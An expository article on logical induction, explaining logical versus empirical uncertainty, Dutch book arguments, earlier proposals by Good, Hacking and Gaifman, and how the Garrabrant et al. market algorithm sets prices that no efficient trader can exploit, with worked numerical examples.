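# Logical induction and its extensions: market prices as beliefs about mathematics and the world

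## Uncertainty about mathematics and beliefs as prices

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Logical Induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market that trades shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a belief of 50 per cent. The reasoner does well if no trader with limited computing time can keep making money from the prices. Other researchers have since changed the logic that the sentences obey or added events in the physical world to the market.

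Such a method is needed because mathematicians hold opinions about statements they cannot prove, and they usually have reasons for them. Garrabrant and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture that had a good deal of evidence behind it but no proof in 2016. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A day later, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A number theorist could reasonably have given the hypothesis a 95 per cent probability the week before, even though its truth was never a matter of chance.

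Evidence of this sort can also shift by degrees. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues report that they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs are exactly two apart. For a quite elementary reason, they could find no answer in probability theory to how much they should have raised it.

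### Two ways of not knowing an output

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program that the observer knows in full. The observer may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see. The observer may also be unsure when nothing is hidden, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and the observer has not had time to work that out.

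Uncertainty about the coin is *empirical uncertainty*, because reasoning alone cannot reveal how it landed and someone has to look. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*. The observer already has all the information that determines the digit and can work it out with enough time and paper.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, works well for the coin but doesn't help with the digit, because there is no observation to apply it to. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer, for example, may be unsure both of the load on a bridge and of what the equations imply for that load. Later researchers have tried to price both kinds in one market, but the 2016 paper deals only with logical uncertainty.

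### Why probability theory assumes logical omniscience

Standard probability theory does something worse than stay silent about the digit. It rules out being unsure of it.

The trouble starts from a harmless law. If *A* implies *B*, then *A* cannot be more probable than *B*. Drawing the queen of hearts implies drawing a red card, so a red card is at least as likely as the queen of hearts. To derive the law, split the cases in which *B* holds into those where *A* holds as well and those where it does not. Since *A* never occurs without *B*, the first group is simply all the cases of *A*, and so

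P(*B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* and not *A*).

The last term cannot be negative, which gives P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*).

Now let *B* be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. Let *A* be "1 + 1 = 2". The digits of π are fixed by arithmetic, so there is no possible case in which *A* is true and *B* is false. *A* therefore implies *B* in the sense that the law requires. Since P(*A*) is 1, P(*B*) must also be 1, and a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation of *B* shows that P(*B*) must be 0, so the laws rule out a probability of 10 per cent in both cases.

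This argument does not apply to the coin. Even if it did land heads, there is a possible case in which 1 + 1 = 2 and it landed tails, so the probability of heads need not be 1. But a mathematical truth holds in every possible case, including those a reasoner has never examined. Anyone who obeys the laws of probability exactly must therefore give probability 1 to every theorem and probability 0 to every statement that contradicts one, however long the shortest proof is. Philosophers call this condition *logical omniscience*.

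Some people accept logical omniscience as a description of an ideal reasoner, whom the rest of us resemble imperfectly. This position is consistent, but it is of little use to someone who has to decide today how far to rely on an unproved lemma, because the ideal reasoner would already know whether the lemma is true.

### Losing money for certain

Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 published a well-known argument that anyone who breaks the laws of probability can be made to lose money. This argument is an obstacle to simply dropping the law P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) for mathematical claims.

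Suppose Ann names a price for each statement and is willing to buy or sell shares at that price. She prices both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" at 60 cents. A bookmaker sells her one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the shares turns out to be worth a dollar, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had priced both at 40 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both from her for 80 cents and she would have owed a dollar. A set of bets that loses money for the person who accepts it, whatever happens, is a *Dutch book*. Ann can avoid these losses only if her two prices add up to a dollar.

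Breaking the law about implication also exposes Ann to a Dutch book. Suppose she prices "the card is the queen of hearts" at 30 cents and "the card is red" at 20 cents. The bookmaker sells her a queen share and buys a red share from her, so she is down 10 cents before anyone turns the card over.

| The card | Ann receives on the queen share | Ann owes on the red share | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|
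| Queen of hearts | $1 | $1 | –$0.10 |
| Another red card | $0 | $1 | –$1.10 |
| A black card | $0 | $0 | –$0.10 |

Ann loses whatever the card is. The bookmaker knew nothing about the pack that she did not know, and only had to look at her prices. Her loss therefore seems to reveal a fault in her beliefs rather than bad luck.

Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" replaces the queen and the claim that the digit of π is a 7 replaces the red card. Ann prices the first at a dollar and the second at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, the same pair of trades costs her 90 cents whatever happens. If it is not a 7, the bookmaker sells her a share in the digit claim for 10 cents, and that share was worthless from the start. Both are Dutch books on de Finetti's definition, because it requires a loss only in the logically possible outcomes, and the digit has only one logically possible value.

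But Ann's loss to the bookmaker who knows the digit reflects his extra work more than any conflict among her opinions. He has done a long calculation that she has not done, which gives him an advantage like that of a bookmaker who has peeked at a coin. That bookmaker can also take her money, but nobody would fault her beliefs for it, because the coin might have landed the other way. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues repeat the objection. To be safe from every such bookmaker, Ann would have to know all of logic.

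### Good, Hacking and Gaifman

The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty forty years before Eells. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) asked how probable it is that the millionth digit of π, which nobody had yet calculated, is a 7. The natural answer, at least for someone who has to bet, is about 1/10, but Good admitted that his own theory, like most others, required him to reject it.

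Good's repair was to change the axiom that gave equivalent statements the same probability. His replacement applies only if "you have seen" that the two are equivalent. Until someone has calculated the figure, then, the statement about it need not have the same probability as "1 + 1 = 2", and 1/10 is a permissible opinion. If Ann discovers that two of her opinions clash, her beliefs are *now* unreasonable, but they may have been reasonable yesterday. Good expected the change to appeal to intuitionists, mathematicians who assert a statement only when they have a proof of it. He also thought it had practical uses, since chess players and applied mathematicians constantly save time by relying on things that are merely very likely to be true. One of his examples is assuming that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because the last three terms are close together.

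The philosopher Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967) takes up a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. To comply fully with the theory, a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking resolves this by changing which cases are treated as possible. A set of bets counts against Ann only if it loses in every case that *she* has not yet ruled out. Before she calculates the digit, ten cases are open to her. Buying a share at 10 cents loses 10 cents in nine of them and gains 90 cents in the tenth, so it is an ordinary gamble, not a Dutch book. After she calculates the digit, only one case remains, and she can no longer defend a price of 10 cents.

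Both repairs allow for ignorance, but they probably allow too much. One example in the 2016 paper is a program that has not yet run on the input 7. Suppose Ann prices the claim that it will return 0 and the claim that it will return 1 at 70 cents each. If she has never noticed that a program cannot return both, her prices violate neither Good's axiom nor Hacking's test. Neither gives a reason to price an uncalculated digit at 10 cents rather than 85, either. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar objection to all proposals that suspend the law P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) until someone has proved the implication. Such proposals don't specify what the probabilities should be while a connection is suspected but unproved, which is the situation working mathematicians are in nearly all the time.

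The logician Haim Gaifman gave a precise account of where a reasoner's beliefs should end up. His *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) defines what it means for probabilities to obey the laws of probability when they attach directly to sentences of a formal language, including sentences with "all" and "some". Roughly, a total weight of 1 is spread over all the ways of marking every sentence true or false without contradicting the axioms or the rules of logic, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the markings that make it true. Such probabilities are *coherent*. Every theorem gets probability 1 because it is true in all the markings, so a coherent reasoner is still logically omniscient.

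Garrabrant and colleagues keep Gaifman's coherence, but as a condition on the beliefs that a reasoner approaches after unlimited thought. This frees Ann from the absurd demand today, but by itself it also frees her from nearly every other demand. She could price both claims about the program at a full dollar until it runs, correct herself then, and still be coherent in the end. They therefore also ask for approximate coherence along the way. Once a reasoner can see that two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even if the program has yet to run.

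### Counting only the bets that someone could find

A bookmaker can exploit Ann's prices for the program with less work than her price for the digit. He sells her both shares in the program's output at her price of 70 cents each, for a total of $1.40. At most one of them will pay, so she loses at least 40 cents. The bookmaker doesn't have to run the program, because he only needs to know that a program gives one output for one input. To exploit her price for the digit, he has to calculate the digit.

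Logical induction turns this difference into a rule. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter statement of the theory, describes the rule as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. A betting strategy counts against the reasoner only if an efficient program can produce it. Efficient here means *polynomial-time*, so the time the program needs to produce its bets on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The strategy must also be able to win without limit while risking only a limited loss, a condition that needs a careful definition.

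Both parts of the rule matter for the digits of π. A computer can easily calculate the 87,653rd digit, and a trader who does so may take 90 cents from Ann. The rule allows this because it is a single win of a fixed size. Ann breaks the rule only if a trader has an efficient method that keeps winning over an endless series of digits. No such method exists if the digits are so remote that no efficient program can predict them, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's price for "this digit is a 7" then settles near 10 cents. This is Good's natural answer, which the rule now requires rather than merely allows. The rule also excludes persistent mispricing of pairs of claims. If Ann keeps pricing each of two outputs at 70 cents, for one program after another, a very simple trader collects at least 40 cents every time.

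So the rule constrains beliefs about unproved statements to some extent, which the earlier repairs did not. Any regularity in mathematics that an efficient program can spot is a possible source of steady profit, so prices that ignore it will eventually break the rule. The lack of a time limit is a real weakness, since a reasoner may satisfy the rule and still have poor prices for a very long time.

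Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, offers a case in which such prices would be useful. It discusses programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One well-studied program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a time limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The search either succeeds or fails, and gives no intermediate degree of confidence. A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before it finds any proof. It can already read the opponent's code, so it has nothing left to observe. Its uncertainty is purely logical, and the price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates" would measure it.

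### Shares and the rules they follow

A *share* in the home team winning on Saturday is worth $1 if the team wins and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the team has an even chance will buy the share at 30 cents, expecting to gain 20 cents on average, and will sell it at 70. She is indifferent between buying and selling only at 50 cents, so that *price* expresses her probability that the team will win. Good recommended that weather forecasters express their probabilities in a similar way, by offering odds with their forecasts.

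The final score on Saturday evening settles who gets paid, but mathematics has no fixed time when every question is settled. The original market relies instead on a *deductive process*, a slow and reliable source of proofs that adds to its list of proved sentences day by day. A share in the Riemann hypothesis bought for 95 cents in the middle of November 2026 would have been as good as a dollar a week later. Other sentences may never be proved or disproved, and the value of a share in one of those depends on the logic that the market uses.

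Suppose two cousins bet on whether their great-grandfather ever visited Paris, using shares worth a dollar if their side is true. By the law of *excluded middle*, every statement is true or its negation is, so a pair of shares, one on each side, is worth a dollar even if no evidence ever turns up. The original market values such pairs this way. If the shares paid only on documentary proof, the pair might never pay anything, and the two prices would not have to add up to a dollar.

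People seldom notice two further rules because they come so naturally in reasoning. *Contraction* permits using a premise more than once. If Ann knows that the last bus leaves at eleven, she can use that fact both to plan her own evening and to warn a friend, whereas she can use a bus ticket for only one ride. *Weakening* permits leaving a premise unused. Ann can see snow and conclude that she needs a coat without using her knowledge that it is Tuesday, but she cannot ignore a restaurant bill in the same way.

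Sentences in the original market follow both rules, as facts do. Shares are more like the ticket and the bill. A trader who owns one share can sell it only once. A trader who sells a share she doesn't own will owe a dollar if the sentence proves true, and she can't ignore that debt.

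## How the logical inductor sets its prices

Ann has so far priced one or two statements at a time. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed in 2016, someone in her position posts a list of prices every day and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. The market runs forever and has an unlimited supply of traders. Their paper defines what it means to beat such a market, and its main theorem is that a program can generate price lists that no efficient trader beats.

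### Price lists and a supply of proofs

A *pricing* is a computable rule that gives every sentence of a formal language a price, a fraction between 0 and 1. A rule is computable if some program can carry it out in a finite time, however long. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day. The letters φ and ψ stand for sentences, and Pₙ(φ) stands for the price of φ on day *n*.

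Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Ann fills in one column a day, and her beliefs on day *n* are the numbers in column *n*. This definition avoids the question of whether she already believes something she hasn't yet worked out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but anyone who sees a row of twenty ones has to count them, and it is hard to say whether that person knew the answer before counting.

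Facts reach Ann through the *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, in which each set contains the one before. In the paper's standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. One can also picture the process as mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

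### Worlds that nobody has ruled out

Ann also needs a way to value shares in an independent sentence, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. If shares paid only on proof, as in one version of the cousins' bet on Paris, a share in such a sentence would never pay. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that a market with this rule would price the provability of a sentence φ, not φ itself.

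Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares using *worlds*. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For instance, "φ and ψ" must be true exactly when both φ and ψ are true. The worlds still open on day *n* are the propositionally consistent ones in which everything in Dₙ is true. Other researchers have since questioned the assumption that every sentence must be either true or false in a world.

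These rules cover only how "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences. "The 87,653rd digit of π is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" may therefore both be true in the same world. That world remains possible until the deductive process lists a sentence that excludes it, such as "the digit is not both even and odd". A sentence that begins "there is a number" counts as a single unit, whatever follows.

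Such nonsensical worlds stay open because Ann has no general way to tell whether a world contradicts arithmetic. But she can always use a truth table to check whether a way of marking finitely many sentences true or false fits the rules for the connectives and the finite set Dₙ. She doesn't need to know what the sentences mean to do this. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the input to their algorithm as a stream of messages such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true".

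### Orders written as formulas

The order 3φ − 2ψ means "buy three shares of φ and sell two shares of ψ". If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, the trader pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, for a net payment of 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole transaction as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ, where −0.6 is the cash. Like every trade in the market, it is worth exactly zero at that day's prices. Whether the trade was a good one depends on which worlds remain consistent with what is proved later.

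A trader doesn't hand Ann a finished order. She hands over a formula that gives the number of shares she wants at any prices Ann might post. The permitted formulas are the *expressible features*. A trader may build them from the prices of sentences on any day up to the present, from fractions, and from four operations: addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, *x*), a form of division that can never divide by zero. One example is

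max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)).

If φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, the formula gives 0.3. A trader who attaches it to ψ on day 7 buys 0.3 of a share. If φ had cost less than ψ, she would have bought nothing.

A *trading strategy* for day *n* attaches an expressible feature to each of finitely many sentences. A *trader* is an infinite sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit largely for convenience. If they had admitted only traders that run in time proportional to *n*², the same method would have given a market that takes less computation to run but misses more patterns.

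Even a very simple trader can be useful. One trader in the paper compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", buys the cheaper one and sells the other. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50. The trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every propositionally consistent world, so the payouts cancel and the trader gains one cent whether φ is true or false.

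### Net worth and exploitation

A trader's profit on a share, according to some world, is what the share is worth in that world minus what she paid. Let W(φ) be 1 if the world W marks φ true and 0 if W marks it false. Let Tᵢ(φ) be the number of shares of φ that she buys on day *i*, with a minus sign if she sells. Her net worth on day *n* according to W is then the sum of

Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

over all sentences φ and all days *i* up to *n*. A *plausible net worth* is any value that this sum takes in a world still open on day *n*, so she usually has several at once.

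The paper gives the example of a trader who understands basic arithmetic and has some doubts about Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. She buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three shares of its negation at 5 cents each and sells one share of the conjecture at 98 cents. Her net payment is $2.47.

| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Her shares are worth | Her net worth |
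|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $3 | $0.53 |
| True | False | $4 | $1.53 |
| False | True | –$4 | –$6.47 |
| False | False | –$3 | –$5.47 |

All four lines are plausible until the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2". After that, only the first two remain, and she is at least 53 cents ahead whether or not the conjecture is true. Before then, the absurd worlds in the last two lines count against her, so a trader can't stake an unlimited amount on a theorem before the process lists it, even if she is right.

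A trader *exploits* the market if her plausible net worths, taken over all days together, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose Ann always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader never risks more than $10. After that, she gains 50 cents on each purchase, so her net worth has no upper bound and she exploits Ann.

A trader who buys a share of an independent sentence every day at 25 cents does not exploit the market. Her net worth rises without limit, by 75 cents a day, in the worlds where the sentence is true, but it also falls without limit, by 25 cents a day, in the worlds where it is false. If she buys only one share, she can lose at most 25 cents, but she can gain at most 75 cents.

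A trader can exploit the market even with sentences the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of each, φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true, and at least one of the two is true in every world consistent with the axioms, so the trader's shares are worth at least $10.

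| φ | ψ | Her shares are worth | Her net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $20 | $15 |
| True | False | $10 | $5 |
| False | True | $10 | $5 |
| False | False | $0 | –$5 |

When the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", it rules out the last line. In every remaining world, the shares are worth at least $5 more than they cost. If Ann leaves the two prices unchanged, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain at least another $5 each time, whereas she could lose money only in the days before the proof. She exploits Ann even though the deductive process never proves either sentence individually.

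These profits exist only on paper, because nobody will ever find out which of the two sentences to pay on. Garrabrant and colleagues deliberately count them so that Ann cannot price independent sentences however she likes. She cannot keep such a sentence and its negation at 40 cents each, just as she could not keep her two shares in tomorrow's weather at those prices.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*. By the existence theorem, every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. In the one that the proof constructs, only finitely many prices are nonzero on any given day, so Ann can write each list out in full.

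### A sentence about its own price

Traders' orders depend on the prices, and Ann wants to set prices based on what traders will order. Because each depends on the other, there could easily be no price she would accept.

Arithmetic can describe programs, including the program that writes Ann's price lists, so some sentences in the market are about the market itself. A method of Kurt Gödel's makes it possible to construct a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If Ann prices it at 49 cents, the sentence is true, so each share is worth a dollar and buyers gain 51 cents a share. If she prices it at 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so its shares are worthless and sellers keep the whole price.

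Now suppose a trader submits the rule "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one". She buys at 49.9 cents and sells at 50. She trades the sentence at every price, so Ann can't avoid trading with her.

Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this rule by requiring every order to be a *continuous* function of the prices, so that the order never jumps. The trader can still approximate her rule as closely as she likes. For example, she could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and buy 100 × (0.5 − *p*) shares at any price *p* in between, where a negative number means a sale. This order is zero at 50 cents, so Ann can post that price. All four operations in an expressible feature are continuous, which is why traders can use "the larger of two numbers" but not "if".

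The requirement means that a small enough change in price always changes the trader's order only slightly, though she can choose how sharply her order responds to price. The self-referring sentence is true when its price is just below 50 cents and false at exactly 50 cents. Because her order must change continuously, she can't switch fully from buying just below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's prices for an infinite sequence of such sentences approach 50 cents.

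They also suggest other ways to break the circle. A trader might name a range of orders she would accept at the critical price, from selling one share to buying one. Or Ann could hide the prices and let traders draw random truth values, where the probability of "true" equals the price. Ann needs some such method because the buy-or-sell rule leaves her without a price.

### One day's price with two traders

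Suppose that only two traders take an interest in φ today. Ben wants 3 × (0.8 − *p*) shares at price *p*, so he buys below 80 cents and sells above. Clara wants 2 × (0.3 − *p*) shares and changes from buying to selling at 30 cents. Their demands add up to

3 × (0.8 − *p*) + 2 × (0.3 − *p*) = 3 − 5*p*,

which is zero when *p* = 0.6. At 60 cents Ben wants to buy 0.6 shares and Clara wants to sell 0.6 shares.

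| | Ben buys 0.6 shares | Clara sells 0.6 shares | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true | gains 24 cents | loses 24 cents | nothing |
| φ is false | loses 36 cents | gains 36 cents | nothing |

The two traders have in effect bet with each other, and Ann has only passed the money between them. Her price lies between 30 and 80 cents, closer to Ben's figure than to Clara's, because he orders more than she does for each cent of disagreement.

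Demand doesn't always reach zero. A trader who wants 2 − *p* shares still wants one share at $1, the highest price Ann can charge. But a share is never worth more than $1, so a trader who buys at that price cannot gain in any world. A trader who sells a share for $0 cannot gain either. Ann therefore only needs to find prices at which, for each sentence, the traders' combined demand is zero, they are buying at $1, or they are selling at $0.

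### Finding all the prices at once

With one sentence, a continuous demand that starts positive and ends negative must be zero at some price. With many sentences, Ann can't set the prices one by one, because a trader's order for φ may depend on the price of ψ, as it does for the trader who compares φ with "not not φ". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the traders' formulas as joint demand schedules, which specify orders for all the sentences together.

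Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with an adjustment rule. Given any list of prices, the rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares of that sentence the traders want at those prices. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. They admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the rule is continuous, because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, and it turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list.

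Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous rule of this sort leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. A sentence's price stays the same only if the combined order neither buys nor sells the sentence, buys it when the price is already 1, or sells it when the price is already 0. These are the conditions Ann needs, so at these prices the combined order gains nothing in any world.

For Ben and Clara, the rule turns *p* into *p* + 3 − 5*p*, or 3 − 4*p*, which leaves 0.6 unchanged. But Ann can't find that price by repeating the rule. If she starts at 61 cents, the rule sends her to 56 cents, then 76 cents, then 0, then $1, and she then alternates between 0 and $1 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable list of prices exists but doesn't give a method for finding it.

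The exact prices may not be fractions. If a trader wants 1 − 2*p*² shares, her demand is zero only when *p* is the square root of one half, which is not a fraction. Ann therefore accepts a small error. On day *n* she needs prices at which the traders' combined order gains at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar in any world. She goes through all finite lists of fractional prices in a fixed sequence, works out the combined order for each list, and values that order under every way of marking the sentences true or false. She posts the first list that keeps the gain within the limit. The search always ends because, by continuity, fractions close enough to the exact prices will pass.

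For example, 59 cents is an acceptable price for Ben and Clara on day 5, when the allowed error is 1/32 of a dollar, or about 3.1 cents. At that price they want to buy a net 0.05 shares, and they gain 2.05 cents between them if φ is true. On day 6 the allowed error is only about 1.6 cents, so 59 cents is no longer acceptable. The allowed errors for all days add up to $1, so Ann's total loss to the combined order is always less than $1.

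This search is too slow to be practical. For 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are more than 10⁴⁰ lists to try, and each must be checked against about a million ways of marking the sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *New paper* (2016), which described the algorithm as computable but inefficient. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make it fast, and they don't state a running time because it would depend on the order in which Ann tries the fractions and lists the traders.

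### Capping each trader's losses

If Ann faced only one trader, her work would be done, because that trader could never gain as much as a dollar. With several traders, her guarantee covers only their combined order. Suppose Ben gains a dollar every day and Clara loses a dollar every day. Clara's losses cancel Ben's gains, so Ann's prices pass the test even though Ben exploits her.

To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues give each trader an allowance of *b* dollars and shrink any order that might cost her more than she has left. For each open world, let A be what remains of the allowance in that world after her earlier trades, and let L be the amount that today's order would lose there. They multiply the order by

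1 / max(1, L/A),

using the world that gives the smallest result. An order that she can afford in every open world goes through unchanged.

Suppose Clara has 9 cents left. At a price of 70 cents, she wants to sell 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 shares. If φ is true, she loses 30 cents on each share, or 24 cents in all, so the cap multiplies her order by 9/24 and she sells 0.3 shares. Ben wants to buy 0.3 shares at 70 cents, so the market clears at that price. The price was 60 cents when Clara had enough money, and it has moved 10 cents towards Ben's opinion because she has less to bet with.

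The cap also shuts a trader out for good once her original orders, at full size, would have used up the allowance in a world that was open at the time. Clara therefore can't trade again under that allowance, even if φ later turns out to be false and she would have won the bet. This rule guarantees that no capped trader ever falls more than *b* dollars behind in an open world, and it doesn't affect any trader who would never have lost that much.

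It matters that the cap shrinks an order gradually, because cancelling any order that a trader cannot cover would bring back the jumps that continuity was meant to exclude. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the algorithm with this simpler cancelling rule and write that the change makes no difference, but an example shows that it does. Suppose Dan wants to sell one share at any price and has 30 cents left, so he can cover a loss only if the price is at least 70 cents. Just below 70 cents, his order is cancelled and Ben wants about 0.3 shares that nobody is selling. At 70 cents, Dan offers his whole share, about 0.7 more than Ben wants. No price balances the two orders, whereas with gradual shrinking they clear at about 57 cents.

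### Pooling an endless list of traders

Ann also needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders. There is no general way to tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every polynomial. On day *n*, Ann runs the program for at most the number of steps given by the polynomial's value at *n*. If it has produced a valid trading strategy by then, she uses that strategy. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains all the efficiently computable traders and no others.

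Ann cannot know how much a trader might have to lose before starting to win, so the pool contains a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar allowance. The copy of trader number *k* with an allowance of *b* dollars has its orders multiplied by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so the first trader's $1 copy trades at a quarter of full size and the tenth trader's $5 copy at 1/32,768. Garrabrant and colleagues call the combination a trading firm.

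The weights shrink fast enough to limit the firm's losses. A copy can lose at most its allowance times its weight. For the first trader's copies, these maximum losses are 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + 4/32 and so on, which add up to $1. The second trader's copies can lose at most 50 cents in total, the third's 25 cents, and so on, so the firm can never be more than $2 behind.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but Ann can work it out each day. Trader *k* doesn't trade until day *k*, so she only has to consider *n* traders on day *n*. Because prices lie between 0 and 1, she can calculate an upper limit on what each of these traders could have lost so far, whatever the prices were. All the copies of a trader with allowances above that limit place identical orders, so she can combine them into a single term.

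In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues pooled the traders differently. They gave trader number *k* a single scaled-down stand-in that could lose at most 1/2ᵏ of a dollar. One stand-in per trader was enough because the list of traders already includes copies of each strategy at every smaller scale, so any winning strategy has some version that fits within its limit. They then proved that no stand-in's net worth ever reaches $3.

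### Why no trader exploits the prices

The algorithm for the logical inductor has two steps, which it repeats each day. On day n, Ann first puts together the firm's strategy, using the price lists she has already posted. She then searches for prices at which that strategy gains at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar in any world.

Suppose some efficiently computable trader, Eve, still exploits Ann's prices. Eve is number *k* on the list. The firm's version of her misses the first *k* − 1 days, but those days can change her net worth only by a fixed amount, so this version exploits the market too. Its net worth also has a floor, so its losses always stay below some whole number of dollars, *b*. The cap therefore never affects the copy with an allowance of *b* dollars, and this copy makes all of Eve's trades from day *k* onwards.

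The firm holds that copy at a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. At worst, all its other copies together lose $2. In every open world, then,

firm's net worth ≥ (copy's net worth) / 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2.

If the copy's net worth is unbounded, so is the firm's, because dividing an unbounded quantity by a fixed number leaves it unbounded. But Ann chose her prices so that the firm gains at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, so its total gain stays below $1. This is a contradiction, so Eve cannot exist. The argument does not depend on what the sentences mean or where the proofs come from, so it works for any deductive process.

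The same inequality limits what a trader can win. Since the firm's net worth stays below $1, the copy's must stay below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. That is $12 for the first trader on the list if she never falls $1 behind, and $98,304 for the tenth if she never falls $5 behind. For the hundredth trader, even with a $1 allowance, the limit is more than 10³⁰ dollars. A trader's place on the list depends only on the order in which Ann happens to list the programs, so a very simple strategy may be far down it.

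## What the logical inductor learns and where it falls short

The only guarantee about Ann's prices is that no efficient trader can exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their other results about logical inductors from it, nearly always in the same way. For each good property, they construct an efficient trader who would profit repeatedly at limited risk if the prices lacked it. The guarantee rules out such a trader, so the prices must have the property. The simplest versions of these traders switch abruptly between buying and selling, which the market forbids, so the full proofs use smoother ones.

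### Prices that settle and fit together

The price Pₙ(φ) of every sentence φ approaches a limit P∞(φ) as *n* grows. Suppose Ann's price for φ swung between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. The trader would gain 20 cents a round and never be more than 40 cents behind, and would therefore exploit Ann.

The trader in the proof never holds more than one share because the definition of exploitation requires that her possible losses stay bounded. Another trader might buy ten shares in the first dip, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third. He also profits from every completed round, but he doesn't exploit the market, because the amount he could lose while he holds the shares grows without limit.

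The limit prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense. This follows if theorems end at $1, refutable sentences end at $0, and "φ or ψ" ends at the sum of the prices of φ and ψ whenever the axioms prove that they exclude each other. Suppose φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 and "φ or ψ" at 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out φ and ψ both being true, a trader can buy "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sell the other two for a total of 70. If one of them is true, she collects a dollar and owes a dollar, and if neither is, she collects and owes nothing. She keeps 10 cents in both cases and can repeat the trade the next day.

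Good behaviour in the limit is fairly easy to achieve, though, and Abram Demski had already published a computable method with fully coherent limits in 2012. Logical inductors are interesting mainly because their prices improve before the proofs are found.

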